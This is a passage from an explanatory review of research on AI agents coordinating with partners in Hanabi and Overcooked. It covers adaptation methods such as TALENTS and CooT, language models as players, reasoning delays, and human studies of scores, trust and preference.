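An agent without a list of types can still adapt by continuing its training with the new partner. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, measured how long this takes in two-player Hanabi. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points an agent misses while it learns:

R_T = T C* − E[ Σₜ Cₜ ],

where Cₜ is the score in game t, T is the number of games and C* is the best possible score, usually set at 25.

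An agent can have low regret without adapting. Over 1,000 games, an agent that always scores 20 has a regret of 5,000. One that scores 5 in each of the first 300 games and 24 in each game after that has a regret of 6,700, although only the second agent learned. Nekoei and colleagues therefore also compared scores at different stages.

One study tested agents trained with Off-Belief Learning and with two ordinary self-play methods, with and without Other-Play. Each agent played with five partners whose policies stayed fixed. The agents needed millions of games to adapt well to a partner with a different training method or network design.

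The simplest method, independent Q-learning (IQL), treats the partner as part of the environment. With the most varied group of partners, the IQL and Off-Belief Learning agents started with about the same score. The IQL agent was ahead after 20,000 games, and the Off-Belief Learning agent overtook it only after about 200,000. Adding Other-Play to the self-play methods made adaptation worse.

Nekoei and colleagues point out that the agents' original training had not taught them to adapt quickly. Zero-shot training rewards a policy that works with partners from the same method, so it doesn't reward agents for learning to tell partners apart. Off-Belief Learning even trains the agent to interpret past moves as if one particular policy had made them, whoever the partner is. The agents can therefore adapt only by changing their network's weights, which takes many small steps. Updating the weights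 more often per game helped, but even well-tuned agents needed thousands of games to adapt, far more than a person would play with them.

### TALENTS

Two recent methods for Overcooked move the slow learning into training, so that the network's weights can stay fixed during play. TALENTS, which *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduced, adapts within a single game. Its training has four steps:

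1. Record games between artificial cooks with different habits. For the human study, the researchers used 24 cooks that earned or lost extra points for jobs such as washing plates or chopping.
2. Train a network to compress 50 timesteps of a cook's play into eight numbers, and to predict the cook's next 50 actions from those numbers and the state of the kitchen.
3. Sort the resulting points into clusters, each of which stands for one strategy. In one layout, an automatic criterion chose 11 clusters.
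4. Train a single agent with partners generated from the clusters. In each game the agent knows which cluster its partner comes from, and it learns to make some actions more likely and others less likely for that cluster.

During a real game, nobody tells the agent the cluster. Each cluster c gives a probability p_c(a) for the action a that the partner has just taken, and the agent updates the cluster's weight w_c in two stages:

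w̃_c ∝ w_c p_c(a)^η, then w_c = (1 − α) w̃_c + α/K.

K is the number of clusters, and η sets how much each action affects the weights. With η = 1 and α = 0, this is Bayes' rule. The second stage, called fixed share, returns a little weight to every cluster at each timestep, in case the partner has changed strategy. The agent then acts as if its partner belonged to the cluster with the most weight.

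In the Hanabi example, five immediate plays in a row raise the odds that the partner is bold rather than cautious from even to 32,768 to 1 under Bayes' rule. If she then turns cautious, she has to leave seven hinted cards unplayed before the agent rates her as more likely to be cautious. With α = 0.4, the value TALENTS uses, one unplayed card is enough, but a single odd action can also mislead the agent. TALENTS reduces this risk by setting η to 0.2, which gives each action less weight.

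The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each played three four-minute games in one of three layouts. They played one game with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with a best response to the 24 cooks, in random order. The kitchens were harder than the standard ones, with two recipes, three kinds of cooking station and time limits on orders. The agents acted more slowly than they could, because people managed only three or four actions a second in a game that allowed ten.

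Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either of the other agents (p = .003 for the overall comparison, p < .05 for each pair). People also rated it significantly higher than the best-response agent for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. The researchers excluded inactive players and careless survey answers. Judging by the reported statistics, this left scores from about 85 people and ratings from just over 60.

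### Coordination Transformers

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) presents the Coordination Transformer, an agent that learns from earlier games with the same partner. Its context, the input the network uses to choose an action, holds records of up to five recent episodes. The agent has no explicit list of partner types and doesn't calculate the probability that a partner belongs to one.

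To train the network, the researchers collected games in which each of 36 artificial partners, many with private preferences, played with a best response to it. Each training example contains five episodes with one partner and a separate situation from the recordings, and the network learns to predict the action that this partner's best response would take there. Because the situation doesn't follow on from the episodes, the network can't succeed just by continuing a sequence. It has to use the episodes to infer how the partner plays.

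With a new partner, CooT starts with an empty context. After each episode of 200 timesteps, it adds the record of that episode and, once the context is full, drops the oldest one. A context of five episodes worked best in Coordination Ring, averaging 41.1 points, compared with 33.9 for one episode and 36.0 for seven. Wang and colleagues suspect that older episodes can mislead CooT because both its own play and its partner's situation have changed.

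Thirty-six people compared CooT with three other agents in Coordination Ring: HSP, MEP and a clone of the best responses that had no access to earlier episodes. They played eight episodes in a row with each agent, in random order, and knew the agents only by colour. More people ranked CooT first than any other agent.

The comments were more mixed. Nine people described CooT as adapting to them, compared with five for HSP, four for MEP and three for the clone. One participant wrote that CooT blocked the way at first but then learned to take the soup after the person had added the onion. Another complained that CooT refused to adapt and that the two kept getting stuck. Thirteen people commented negatively on CooT and 11 on MEP.

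An earlier version of the paper reports a smaller test in the same layout, in which 12 people averaged 53.7 points with CooT, 48.8 with MEP, 45.7 with the clone and 36.4 with HSP. The margins of error for the first three overlap, so this is only weak evidence that people score higher with CooT.

### Faster adaptation or a better start?

An adaptive agent can beat a fixed one because it learns about its partner or because it was already better in the first episode. CooT's simulated tests help separate these explanations, because the agent knows nothing about its partner in the first episode. The last two columns below are calculated from the averages that Wang and colleagues report for episodes 1, 1–5 and 1–10.

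| Layout | GAMMA, episode 1 | CooT, episode 1 | CooT, episodes 2–5 | CooT, episodes 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 29.8 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Counter Circuit | 9.6 | 21.3 | 21.0 | 24.4 |

In Coordination Ring, CooT and GAMMA start at the same level, and CooT then gains about 12 points, mostly within the next four episodes. This gain shows CooT adapting to its partner, thousands of times faster than retraining did in Hanabi. In Counter Circuit, CooT scores more than twice as much as GAMMA before it has seen its partner play and improves little afterwards, so most of its lead there comes from a better starting policy.

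Much of CooT's lead over HSP, the best fixed agent in these tests, also did not come from adaptation. CooT averaged 68.8 points over five layouts and HSP 56.2. About three quarters of the difference comes from one layout, a variant of Forced Coordination in which both cooks can reach the onions and pots. CooT scored 102 there and HSP 55, but CooT hardly improved from one episode to the next. In the earlier version of the paper, the clone scored 98 in this layout with no information about its partner. In Coordination Ring, CooT clearly did adapt, which brought it from a weaker start to roughly HSP's level, with 38.3 points against HSP's 41.1.

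Estimating a partner's type can also lower scores if the list of types is poor. Wang and colleagues tested PLASTIC, an older method that uses Bayes' rule to choose among ready-made best responses. It averaged 19.4 points in Coordination Ring, while the clone, which ignores the partner's identity, averaged 26.2.

For TALENTS, the evidence about adaptation comes only from simulations. In one test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game. An agent without the fixed-share step failed to update its estimate and scored less than the normal agent in the rest of the game. In another test, an agent with 11 clusters averaged 866 points, while one with a single cluster, which has nothing to infer, averaged 651. But agents with four and 16 clusters did no better than the single-cluster agent, and changing the number of clusters also changes the agent's training partners. The human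 study did not test TALENTS with its adaptation switched off, so the agent's higher scores with people could come from its training, its adaptation or both.

### When both partners adjust

All these methods estimate something about the partner as if it were independent of the agent, but people respond to the agent they are playing with. Suppose a person fetches every plate because the agent never does. The agent infers that she likes fetching plates and leaves them to her, so she has to keep fetching them. The estimate predicts her actions correctly but is wrong about what she would do if the agent behaved differently.

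Two players who both adapt can also repeatedly fail to coordinate. In Coordination Ring, suppose an agent going clockwise collides with a person going anticlockwise. Each expects the other to continue and so turns round, and they collide again. If both always respond this way, they never agree on a direction. They would do better if one of them kept going the same way. They would also do better if each turned round at random half the time. There would then be a 50% chance after each collision that exactly one of them turned, so they would need two attempts on average.

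An agent's influence on its partner can distort its estimate of that partner even when the partner doesn't learn. Canaan and colleagues generated three populations of about 310 rule-based Hanabi agents. They classified each agent by how often it gave a hint when it could and by how much it knew from hints about the cards it played, and prepared a suitable response to each class. They then compared an agent that knew its partner's class, one that estimated the class during play, and one that always used the best all-round policy.

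| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Knows the partner's class | 12.99 |
| Uses one policy with everyone | 12.25 |
| Estimates the partner's class | 10.37 |

Knowing the partner's class raised the score by about 0.7 points, but trying to estimate it lowered the score by almost two. One adaptive agent's estimates of how much its partners knew about the cards they played were off by 0.27 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 where each class was only 0.05 wide. Canaan and colleagues think this happened because they had measured the partners' habits in self-play. A partner that plays any card it considers safe enough will know less about the cards it plays when its teammate gives less informative hints. It then seems to belong to a different class, although its rules are the same. Canaan and colleagues suggest that an agent could try several ways of playing and observe how the partner responds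 to each.

The newer experiments provide little evidence about partners who learn. Nekoei and colleagues kept their partners fixed and left partners who learn for future work. CooT's simulated partners didn't react to how it played, and the earlier version of the CooT paper lists mutual adaptation as an open problem. TALENTS can follow a partner who changes strategy, but its update treats the change as a random switch, not as a response to something the agent did.

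When an agent plays with a real person, the score may rise from one episode to the next because the agent adapted, the person did, or both. A person who plays eight episodes with CooT also learns the layout and the agent's habits. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some participants a version of CooT that starts every episode with an empty context. Any improvement with that version would have to come from the person.

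## Language models as players

Unlike the agents described so far, which learned their game by playing it, often millions of times, a language model can play without any practice. It learned to predict text by training on a vast collection of writing, which probably includes the rules of Hanabi and advice on how to play it, so a program only has to describe the game to it in words.

On each turn, a program describes what the player can see and lists the legal moves. The model writes its reasoning and names a move, and the program carries it out. Researchers call the text and code around the model a scaffold. A scaffold can only list the cards, or it can do part of the player's reasoning, such as working out what each card could still be. The model has access to earlier turns only if the scaffold includes them in the next prompt.

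### Three scaffolds for Hanabi

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* compares 17 models. Each played ten games with copies of itself at every team size from two to five, using the same shuffles as the other models. The researchers wrote three scaffolds:

- Watson gives the minimum: the visible cards, the tokens, the discard pile and what hints have directly told each player. If a hint points to a player's second card as red, the prompt lists that card as red.
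- Sherlock adds deductions from the game software, such as that the player's first card can't be red because the hint didn't point to it. It also gives general strategy advice and asks the model to calculate probabilities before it moves.
- Mycroft takes the deductions away again. The model has to write its own notes on what everyone knows, and it gets those notes back on its next turn, along with its last move and its reasons for it.

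Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, generally averaged more than 13 points out of 25 with Watson or Sherlock, while the other models averaged less than 10. The best models averaged roughly 15 to 18. With Sherlock, for example, Grok-3-mini averaged 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four. The researchers estimated that experienced human players score about 18 to 23. Teams that lost all three lives kept their points, so official scores would be lower.

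Sherlock's extra information helped nearly all the reasoning models, although o4-mini gained only 0.6 points on average. It lowered the scores of nearly all the other models, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1 points. A smaller test suggests that using the deductions matters more than having them. Grok-3-mini played the same five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 with an earlier benchmark's prompt that listed each card's possible identities, and 15.4 without the list. With Sherlock, which includes the list and a request for probabilities, it averaged 16.1.

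The four best reasoning models also played with Mycroft and scored an average of 2.7 points lower than with Sherlock. The drop was about 1.2 points for o3 and about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models therefore had trouble keeping track of who knows what over a long game, apart from any trouble choosing a move once the facts were laid out.

Most of these models date from 2025. The comparison did not include GPT-6 or other current models, so its scores don't show how well a language model can play Hanabi now.

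### Mixed teams and a small trained model

Agents trained by self-play often scored almost nothing with unfamiliar partners, but the language models' scores did not collapse when two different models played together. With Mycroft, teams made up only of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between. In the five-player game, the single Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points even though it took only a fifth of the turns. A likely reason is that both models learned from similar human writing and never had the chance to develop a private code. But the test covered only one pair of models and included no human players.

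The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on records of stronger models playing. Imitating their moves raised its score by about 21%. The model then reliably pointed out 1s early in the game and played them, which it had rarely done before.

Reinforcement learning worked much better. Qwen3-4B earned rewards based on a language model's ratings of each possible move. Its average score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 points with Sherlock and from about 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft, around three points behind o4-mini in both cases. Its success rate also rose from about 61% to 72% in a different cooperative game, in which ten players each propose a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target.

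### Explaining a hint and acting on it

*LLM-Hanabi* measures how well players in five-player games understand each other's reasons separately from the team's score, which doesn't show this. A player giving a hint states the reason for it and predicts how the receiver will interpret it. After the game, another language model compares these statements with the receiver's interpretation. The first-order score measures how well that interpretation matches the giver's reason, and the second-order score measures how well the giver predicted it.

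The table shows five of the 14 models, with game scores converted to the usual 25-point scale.

| Model | Game score | First-order score (of 100) | Second-order score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5 | 87 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 | 84 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B | 7.1 | 84 | 60 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.9 | 73 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 82 | 70 |

Game scores correlated more strongly with first-order scores (0.76) than with second-order scores (0.58). The researchers conclude that reading a partner's reasons correctly matters more than predicting how the partner will read yours. The correlation could also arise because more capable models do better at everything. Llama 3.3 70B explained hints better than Qwen3-30B but scored less than half as many points in the game, so a model that explains hints better doesn't always play better.

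The statements are also imperfect evidence of understanding. A model's written reason may not be what led to its move, and when the receiver is a copy of the giver, their explanations may match simply because the two write alike.

Sun and colleagues tested older models in six fixed positions, each with one correct move. Gemini 2.5 Flash always solved the five that need only first-order reasoning. In the sixth, the version of the finesse in which the player has to wait, it was right only about 20% of the time. Its accuracy there rose to 100% when a planning program did the difficult part of the reasoning, working out the consequences of each move and limiting the model's choice to the top three.

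Advice from the planner could also make play worse. Llama 3.1 70B solved the finesse in all 20 attempts without help, but when it saw the planner's shortlist and was free to ignore it, it rejected the correct recommendation 90% of the time.

### With models of human players

With the two-player human proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues trained, DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt described the H-Group conventions.

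*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* reports that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points when playing with a copy of itself. Dizdarević and colleagues used a different partner and also scored games differently, giving zero points to a team that lost all its lives. In their tests, DeepSeek-R1's median score was zero even when it knew the conventions. More than half of its games must therefore have scored zero, and the rest must have averaged over 20 points. Its main problem was making mistakes that lost the team all its lives, since it played well in the other games.

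With three players, DeepSeek-R1 had the best initial result among methods limited to the released games, though Off-Belief Learning was not tested. Its result was almost the same with or without the conventions.

### Thinking while the kitchen keeps moving

Language models are often too slow for Overcooked, where the soup and the partner don't wait while they think.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such delays reduce models' success on 20 games and 30 web tasks, none of them Overcooked. When the clock stopped while the model was reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks at high reasoning effort. When the clock kept running, they completed 14% and 24%, respectively. On the games, people succeeded in 72% of attempts and the best model in 31.7%, but the models did far better than people on the web tasks.

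People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. In a kitchen that runs at four timesteps a second, the models' delay lasts about 12 to 44 timesteps, and a soup cooks in 20. A model's command to fetch a plate may therefore come after its partner has served the soup.

Faster computers would only partly solve this. Tang and colleagues also ran a version in which the clock advanced by one second for every 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) the model wrote, however fast the computer was. The two models completed 30% and 34% of the tasks in this version. More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was stopped, but had mixed effects when it was running. A model that answered in under a second still completed only 8% of the tasks in all three of its attempts.

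Designers therefore split the work between a slow part that reasons and a fast part that acts. In some designs, the slow part finishes before play begins. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a language model to write two decision trees for Overcooked, one to predict the partner's behaviour and one to choose the agent's action. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) uses a fast model to play and a slower one to analyse its failures between attempts. In *CoWork-X* (2026), two AI cooks share a library of skills for a burger kitchen where they must act more than once a second. A plan made beforehand can't account for what a particular person does during the game, so other designs run both parts at the same time.

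### DPMT step by step

Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DPMT*, built an agent of this second kind for a harder version of Overcooked, with several recipes, chopping, and soups that burn. It works as follows:

1. A program turns the state of the kitchen and the partner's recent moves into text.
2. The slow system, a large model (GPT-4o), builds a description of the partner in three stages. It first estimates what she knows about the ingredients, orders and tools. From that it infers her style, such as whether she completes whole orders alone or mostly prepares ingredients. It then predicts her next move and the job she is working on.
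3. The fast system, a smaller model such as Llama-13B, reads the kitchen text and the latest description of the partner. It doesn't write out an answer. It calculates how probable each available job would be as the next piece of text and picks the most probable. There are 21 possible jobs, such as "Cook Alice Soup".
4. An ordinary program breaks the job into single steps and carries them out. When the job is done, the fast system picks another.

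The two systems run in parallel, so the fast one never waits for a new description. If the partner changes her plan, the agent may act on an outdated description for a while.

In the first experiment, a human player followed a fixed strategy and played five games with each agent on each of three maps. In the second, 30 people played however they liked and rated the agents' skill, teamwork and understanding of their partner. HLAgent is an earlier language-model agent that can take spoken or written commands, but it received none in these experiments. The last column averages the ratings for the three maps.

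| Agent | Ring | Bottleneck | Quick | Rating by 30 people (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPMT | 121 | 101 | 104 | 4.0 |
| DPMT with Qwen-72B as the slow model | 100 | 95 | 105 | 3.7 |
| HLAgent | 99 | 60 | 87 | 3.0 |
| DPMT without the partner description | 44 | 23 | 9 | 2.1 |

DPMT also had the highest average score on every map in the second experiment. Its lead over HLAgent was largest on Bottleneck, where the cooks have to share a narrow passage.

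The last row is harder to interpret because removing the description also removes everything the large model contributes. The score could have dropped because the system lost a better reasoner, not specifically because it lost a partner model. Li and colleagues also removed the three stages one at a time, and each removal lowered the score on every map. This is better evidence that the content of the description matters, though it comes only from games with the fixed-strategy player.

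### When two players reason equally deeply

More reasoning about a partner can make coordination worse. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a player's order as the number of layers of reasoning it uses about its partner. An order-0 player responds to the situation without modelling its partner's reasoning. An order-1 player assumes its partner is order 0, and an order-2 player assumes its partner is order 1.

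Suppose two players each choose A or B and score only if they choose differently. Both have just chosen A.

| Order | What the player expects of its partner | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change from A | B |
| 1 | a switch to B, as an order-0 player would make | A |
| 2 | staying with A, as an order-1 player would | B |

Two order-0 players both switch and clash again. Two order-1 players each wait for the other to switch, so they clash as well. An order-0 player and an order-2 player both switch, for different reasons, and also clash. The players succeed only if their orders differ by exactly one, because then one of them predicts the other correctly.

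Mu and colleagues ran their tests with agents that all used Llama 3.3 70B. The choice game lasted 15 rounds, and each success earned 5 points. In Overcooked, the agents had up to 100 timesteps to deliver a soup in a symmetrical kitchen with one pot, and a failure counted as 100 timesteps.

| Orders of the two players | Points in the choice game | Timesteps in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
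| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 50 |

Their adaptive agent estimates its partner's order during play. At each step, it predicts what an order-0, an order-1 and an order-2 partner would do, picks one of these predictions and chooses the action that fits it best. It then checks which predictions were right. In one version, called Hedge, the agent picks a prediction at random in proportion to the orders' weights, and each wrong prediction multiplies that order's weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If all three weights start equal and only the order-1 prediction is wrong, the chances of picking the order-0, order-1 and order-2 predictions become 42%, 16% and 42%.

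In one Overcooked game, the first useful evidence came at timestep 5, when both cooks headed for the same spot by the pot. The order-0 partner kept going and blocked the agent, which then gave way. In another game, an order-1 partner stopped to let the agent through, and the agent went ahead with its ingredient.

With partners of a fixed order, the adaptive agent did about as well as an agent of the right order, but two adaptive agents could still fail together. A version that always uses the order with the fewest mistakes so far scored 0 in the choice game with a copy of itself, because both copies kept switching at the same time. Hedge averaged 68 points with its copy because its random choices eventually stopped the two from switching together.

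The benefit depends on the task. When Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game and made the model's answers more random, most mismatched pairs scored over 50 points and one matched pair scored only 46.5. In Overcooked games with a mix of partners, the adaptive agents needed 48 to 49 timesteps on average, and an ordinary agent from population-based training also needed 49. None of these tests used human partners, whose depth of reasoning may change from one moment to the next.

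### Theory of mind or published strategy

Researchers disagree about whether language models reason about other minds. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the debate to Michal Kosinski's report that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests used with children without being trained for them. On a later, harder test, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance. The survey also describes an experiment with a game in which two players do best by taking turns getting their preferred outcome. GPT-4 could explain this solution when asked, but it didn't take turns when it played.

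Hanabi adds another difficulty because people have published so much advice about it. A model that has read "play your newest card when a colour hint points to it" can follow the rule without thinking about why its partner gave the hint. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* argues that the models haven't just memorised solutions to particular positions, because they get decent scores with the minimal Watson prompt. This is probably right, since there are far too many positions to memorise, but a few general rules would cover many of them. One such rule is to point out 1s early, which Qwen3-4B started doing after training.

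Evidence that published conventions help the models is mixed. Conventions nearly doubled DeepSeek-R1's two-player score with the human proxies but barely changed its three-player score. In full games with older models, Sun and colleagues report an average of 6.4 points with conventions in the prompt and 4.2 without, but the higher figure comes from only five games. A related prompt that also tracked what the partner knew averaged 3.9. If conventions do help, the model either didn't fully know them or didn't fully apply them unprompted. But knowing a partner's conventions would also help a player who reasons about minds, so a gain from them can't show whether the model does.

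A better test uses a partner whose habits aren't written down anywhere. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 this way in a version of Overcooked where two cooks on opposite sides of a divider have to make the same salad without talking. GPT-6.1 predicted its partner's intention and chose skills such as "chop", while a program handled the walking. Its partners were trained agents that adapted to what it did.

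When every partner could make every salad, GPT-6.1 succeeded in 89% of episodes. It could pick a recipe and let the partner follow. When each partner could make only two of the six salads, its success rate fell to 33%, because it had to work out which two from the partner's behaviour. The rate rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth, so it learned something about each partner, but slowly.

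An agent trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 77% of the same episodes. It had learned to pick up one ingredient and wait to see whether the partner fetched the matching one. That agent had practised with 30 partners limited in the same ways, while GPT-6.1 had no practice. The gap therefore doesn't show that language models are unable to learn this way of testing a partner.

Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) tested a related skill in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, using a simplified version of The Mind. Two players hold numbered cards and have to play them all in ascending order without communicating. Each player's only clue is how long the other waits, since a long wait suggests they hold no low cards. The researchers paired 150 people and several models with rule-based partners. The people and the larger models tended to play as though they were making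 this inference.

Yang and colleagues conclude that people adapted to their partners but the models did not, at least not efficiently. With a partner that waited in proportion to the gap between cards, people's error rate fell from 18.8% in the first third of their cards to 12.6% in the last third, while GPT-6's stayed at about 9.5%. But with a partner that drew inferences from silence, both reduced their error rates by a little over a quarter, people from 14.6% to 10.7% and GPT-6 from 10.0% to 7.2%. GPT-6 also had less room to improve, because its error rate at the start was lower than people's at the end. However, GPT-6 played a text version that gave it the elapsed time, and models that had to watch the screen in real time took much longer than people to finish.

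## Tests with people: scores, trust and preference

Researchers have to test an agent in games with people to learn how well it cooperates with them and whether they trust it. These tests are slow. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), each participant spent one and a half to two and a half hours on a practice game, six further games and several questionnaires. A program could play thousands of games in that time. Researchers therefore have to rely on few games with people, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they design the study.

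### How researchers design a study with people

Studies differ in whether each person plays with one kind of agent or several. Carroll and colleagues gave each person one kind of Overcooked agent, so they compared different groups of people. Siu and colleagues had each person play with both of their Hanabi agents, so they could compare the same person's games with each agent.

A study comparing two agents usually needs fewer people if each person plays with both. As an invented example, suppose differences in people's skill give scores a standard deviation of 5 points, and luck separately adds a standard deviation of 5 points. If 30 people play one game with one agent and another 30 play one game with the other, the standard error of the difference between the agents' average scores is √(2 × (5² + 5²)/30) = 1.8 points. If the same 30 people play one game with each agent, their skill affects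 both games equally and cancels out, so the standard error is √(2 × 5²/30) = 1.3 points with half as many people.

When each person plays with several agents, they improve with practice, which can distort the comparison. If everyone played with agent A first and was 3 points better by the time they played with agent B, B would seem 3 points better than it is. Researchers prevent this by having half of the people start with B, which they call counterbalancing. This doesn't fully solve the problem if the agents leave people with different habits. For example, someone who has just played with an erratic agent may stop trusting hints from the next one. Comparing only the first agent each person played with avoids this but requires more people.

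Participants may also choose how much they play. In the larger release of Eger and colleagues' games, Fukushima and colleagues found that half of the 228 participants played at most two games, 122 played with only one kind of agent, and 48 played with all three. Averages over all the games therefore mostly reflect the people who kept playing.

Besides the score, researchers often measure trust, which Siu and colleagues define as the attitude that a partner will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Researchers also ask whether people understood the partner's intentions (legibility), whether the partner behaved as expected (predictability), and how much mental effort the games took (workload).

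### Similar scores, different preferences

Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with a learned agent and to like it more. They chose an Other-Play agent, trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and compared it with SmartBot, the rule-based agent with the highest published self-play score.

The 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other, in counterbalanced order and without knowing which was which. After each game, they rated 12 statements, such as "I do not trust the agent", on a scale from 1 to 7. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

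Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709). They rose from the first set of games to the second (p = 0.009), so people were probably still learning.

In the direct comparison, people preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it a better player, more reliable and better at understanding the game. All seven differences were significant. Opinions were split only on which agent took more mental effort, but this did not really favour Other-Play, because some people found it undemanding only after they had given up on cooperating with it.

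Some participants became frustrated with the learned agent. After it ignored several hints, one said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Over three games with each agent, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

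Experienced players were especially critical of Other-Play. Siu and colleagues compared 19 "experts", who rated their own experience at 6 or 7 out of 7, with ten "novices", who rated theirs at 5 or less. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally, but the experts rated Other-Play much lower than the novices did on teamwork, comfort, and how well they and the agent understood each other. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, experts also gave up on the agent more often.

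Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that this helps them less when their partner is unpredictable. Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their play afterwards. Other-Play instead prepares an agent for partners that have trained to play with strangers.

The study compared only one learned agent with one rule-based agent, so it doesn't show that people dislike learned agents in general. They might accept one that made fewer baffling moves. Siu and colleagues propose filtering out obvious mistakes, or training agents with heavier penalties for moves that damage trust.

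The results show that score is a poor substitute for people's opinions. The correlation between a game's score and agreement that "the team is playing well" was 0.275, so the score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in these ratings. People's ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with the score.

A larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), supports this. The researchers first measured several properties of Hanabi agents without human partners, including their performance and measures from information theory and game theory. They then had 241 people play with the agents. Some of the other measures, such as how varied an agent's actions were, predicted people's preferences better than the team's final score did.

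### Which partners people take for human

In 2019, Claire Liang and colleagues compared a Hanabi agent that hints by implication with one that chose hints to reduce its partner's uncertainty about their own cards. The first agent, like Eger and colleagues' Intentional agent, is based on Grice's account of conversation. Fukushima and colleagues report that 246 people completed the survey. Among those who played with the first agent, 41% judged their partner to be human, compared with 24% for the other agent.

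This fits the evidence from Eger and colleagues' games that people usually expect a hint to have a purpose. But people don't necessarily trust or enjoy playing with an agent that seems human. Siu and colleagues point out that seeming human was the only significant result Liang and colleagues reported from their survey questions. All the participants came from online gaming communities, where people may be more used to implied hints than newcomers are.

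### Rating people and programs on the same scale

Studies of human-AI teams often use different questions, which makes their results hard to compare. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues developed two questionnaires for rating either a human or an artificial partner (*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, 2026). Both use ratings from 1 to 6.

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, including one on whether it made its goals clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution.

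In a test of the questionnaires, 94 students each played six games of Hanabi: two with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with a learned agent. They filled in the questionnaires after each pair of games.

| Average rating (1–6) | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
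| Teaming: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The rule-based agent's ratings were surprisingly close to those of the human partners. It scored lower on both cooperativity and overall teaming, but only the difference in cooperativity was statistically significant (p = 0.021). The learned agent was far behind on both scales.

People rated their own contribution about the same whoever their partner was. With the learned agent, those who thought it less competent tended to rate themselves higher (a correlation of −0.36). Attig and colleagues suggest that people may have a favourable view of how cooperative they are. They also point out that Hanabi gives players little opportunity to withhold cooperation, so people may really have contributed about equally in every game.

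The ratings of human partners may be slightly inflated because the researchers told participants whether their partner was a person or a program after the two games but before the questionnaires. This can't explain why one program did so much better than the other, since participants knew that both were programs.

A more serious limitation is that the learned agent, which used the Rainbow method, had trained only with the rule-based agent. Agents trained with a single partner usually play badly with others, and Attig and colleagues expected this one to get low ratings. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, had found that most Rainbow agents play well only with partners they met in training, although training with one particular partner produced a much more general policy. The students' ratings are therefore weak evidence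 about agents designed to play with strangers.

Attig and colleagues also did not compare the ratings with game scores, which they recommend for future work. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the students disliked the learned agent because their teams scored badly or because its moves made no sense to them. Siu and colleagues' study separates these explanations better because scores with their agents were similar.

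### A team score can hide who did the work

In Overcooked, one skilled cook can earn most of the points. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) illustrate this in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* with two small experiments in their own version of Cramped Room. They present the experiments as demonstrations of their research software, not definitive studies.

The researchers trained an agent in self-play until two copies delivered an average of 7.5 dishes per episode. They then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to play 20 episodes, either with this agent or with another person. After excluding inactive or absent participants, they had data from 18 human pairs and 23 people who played with the agent.

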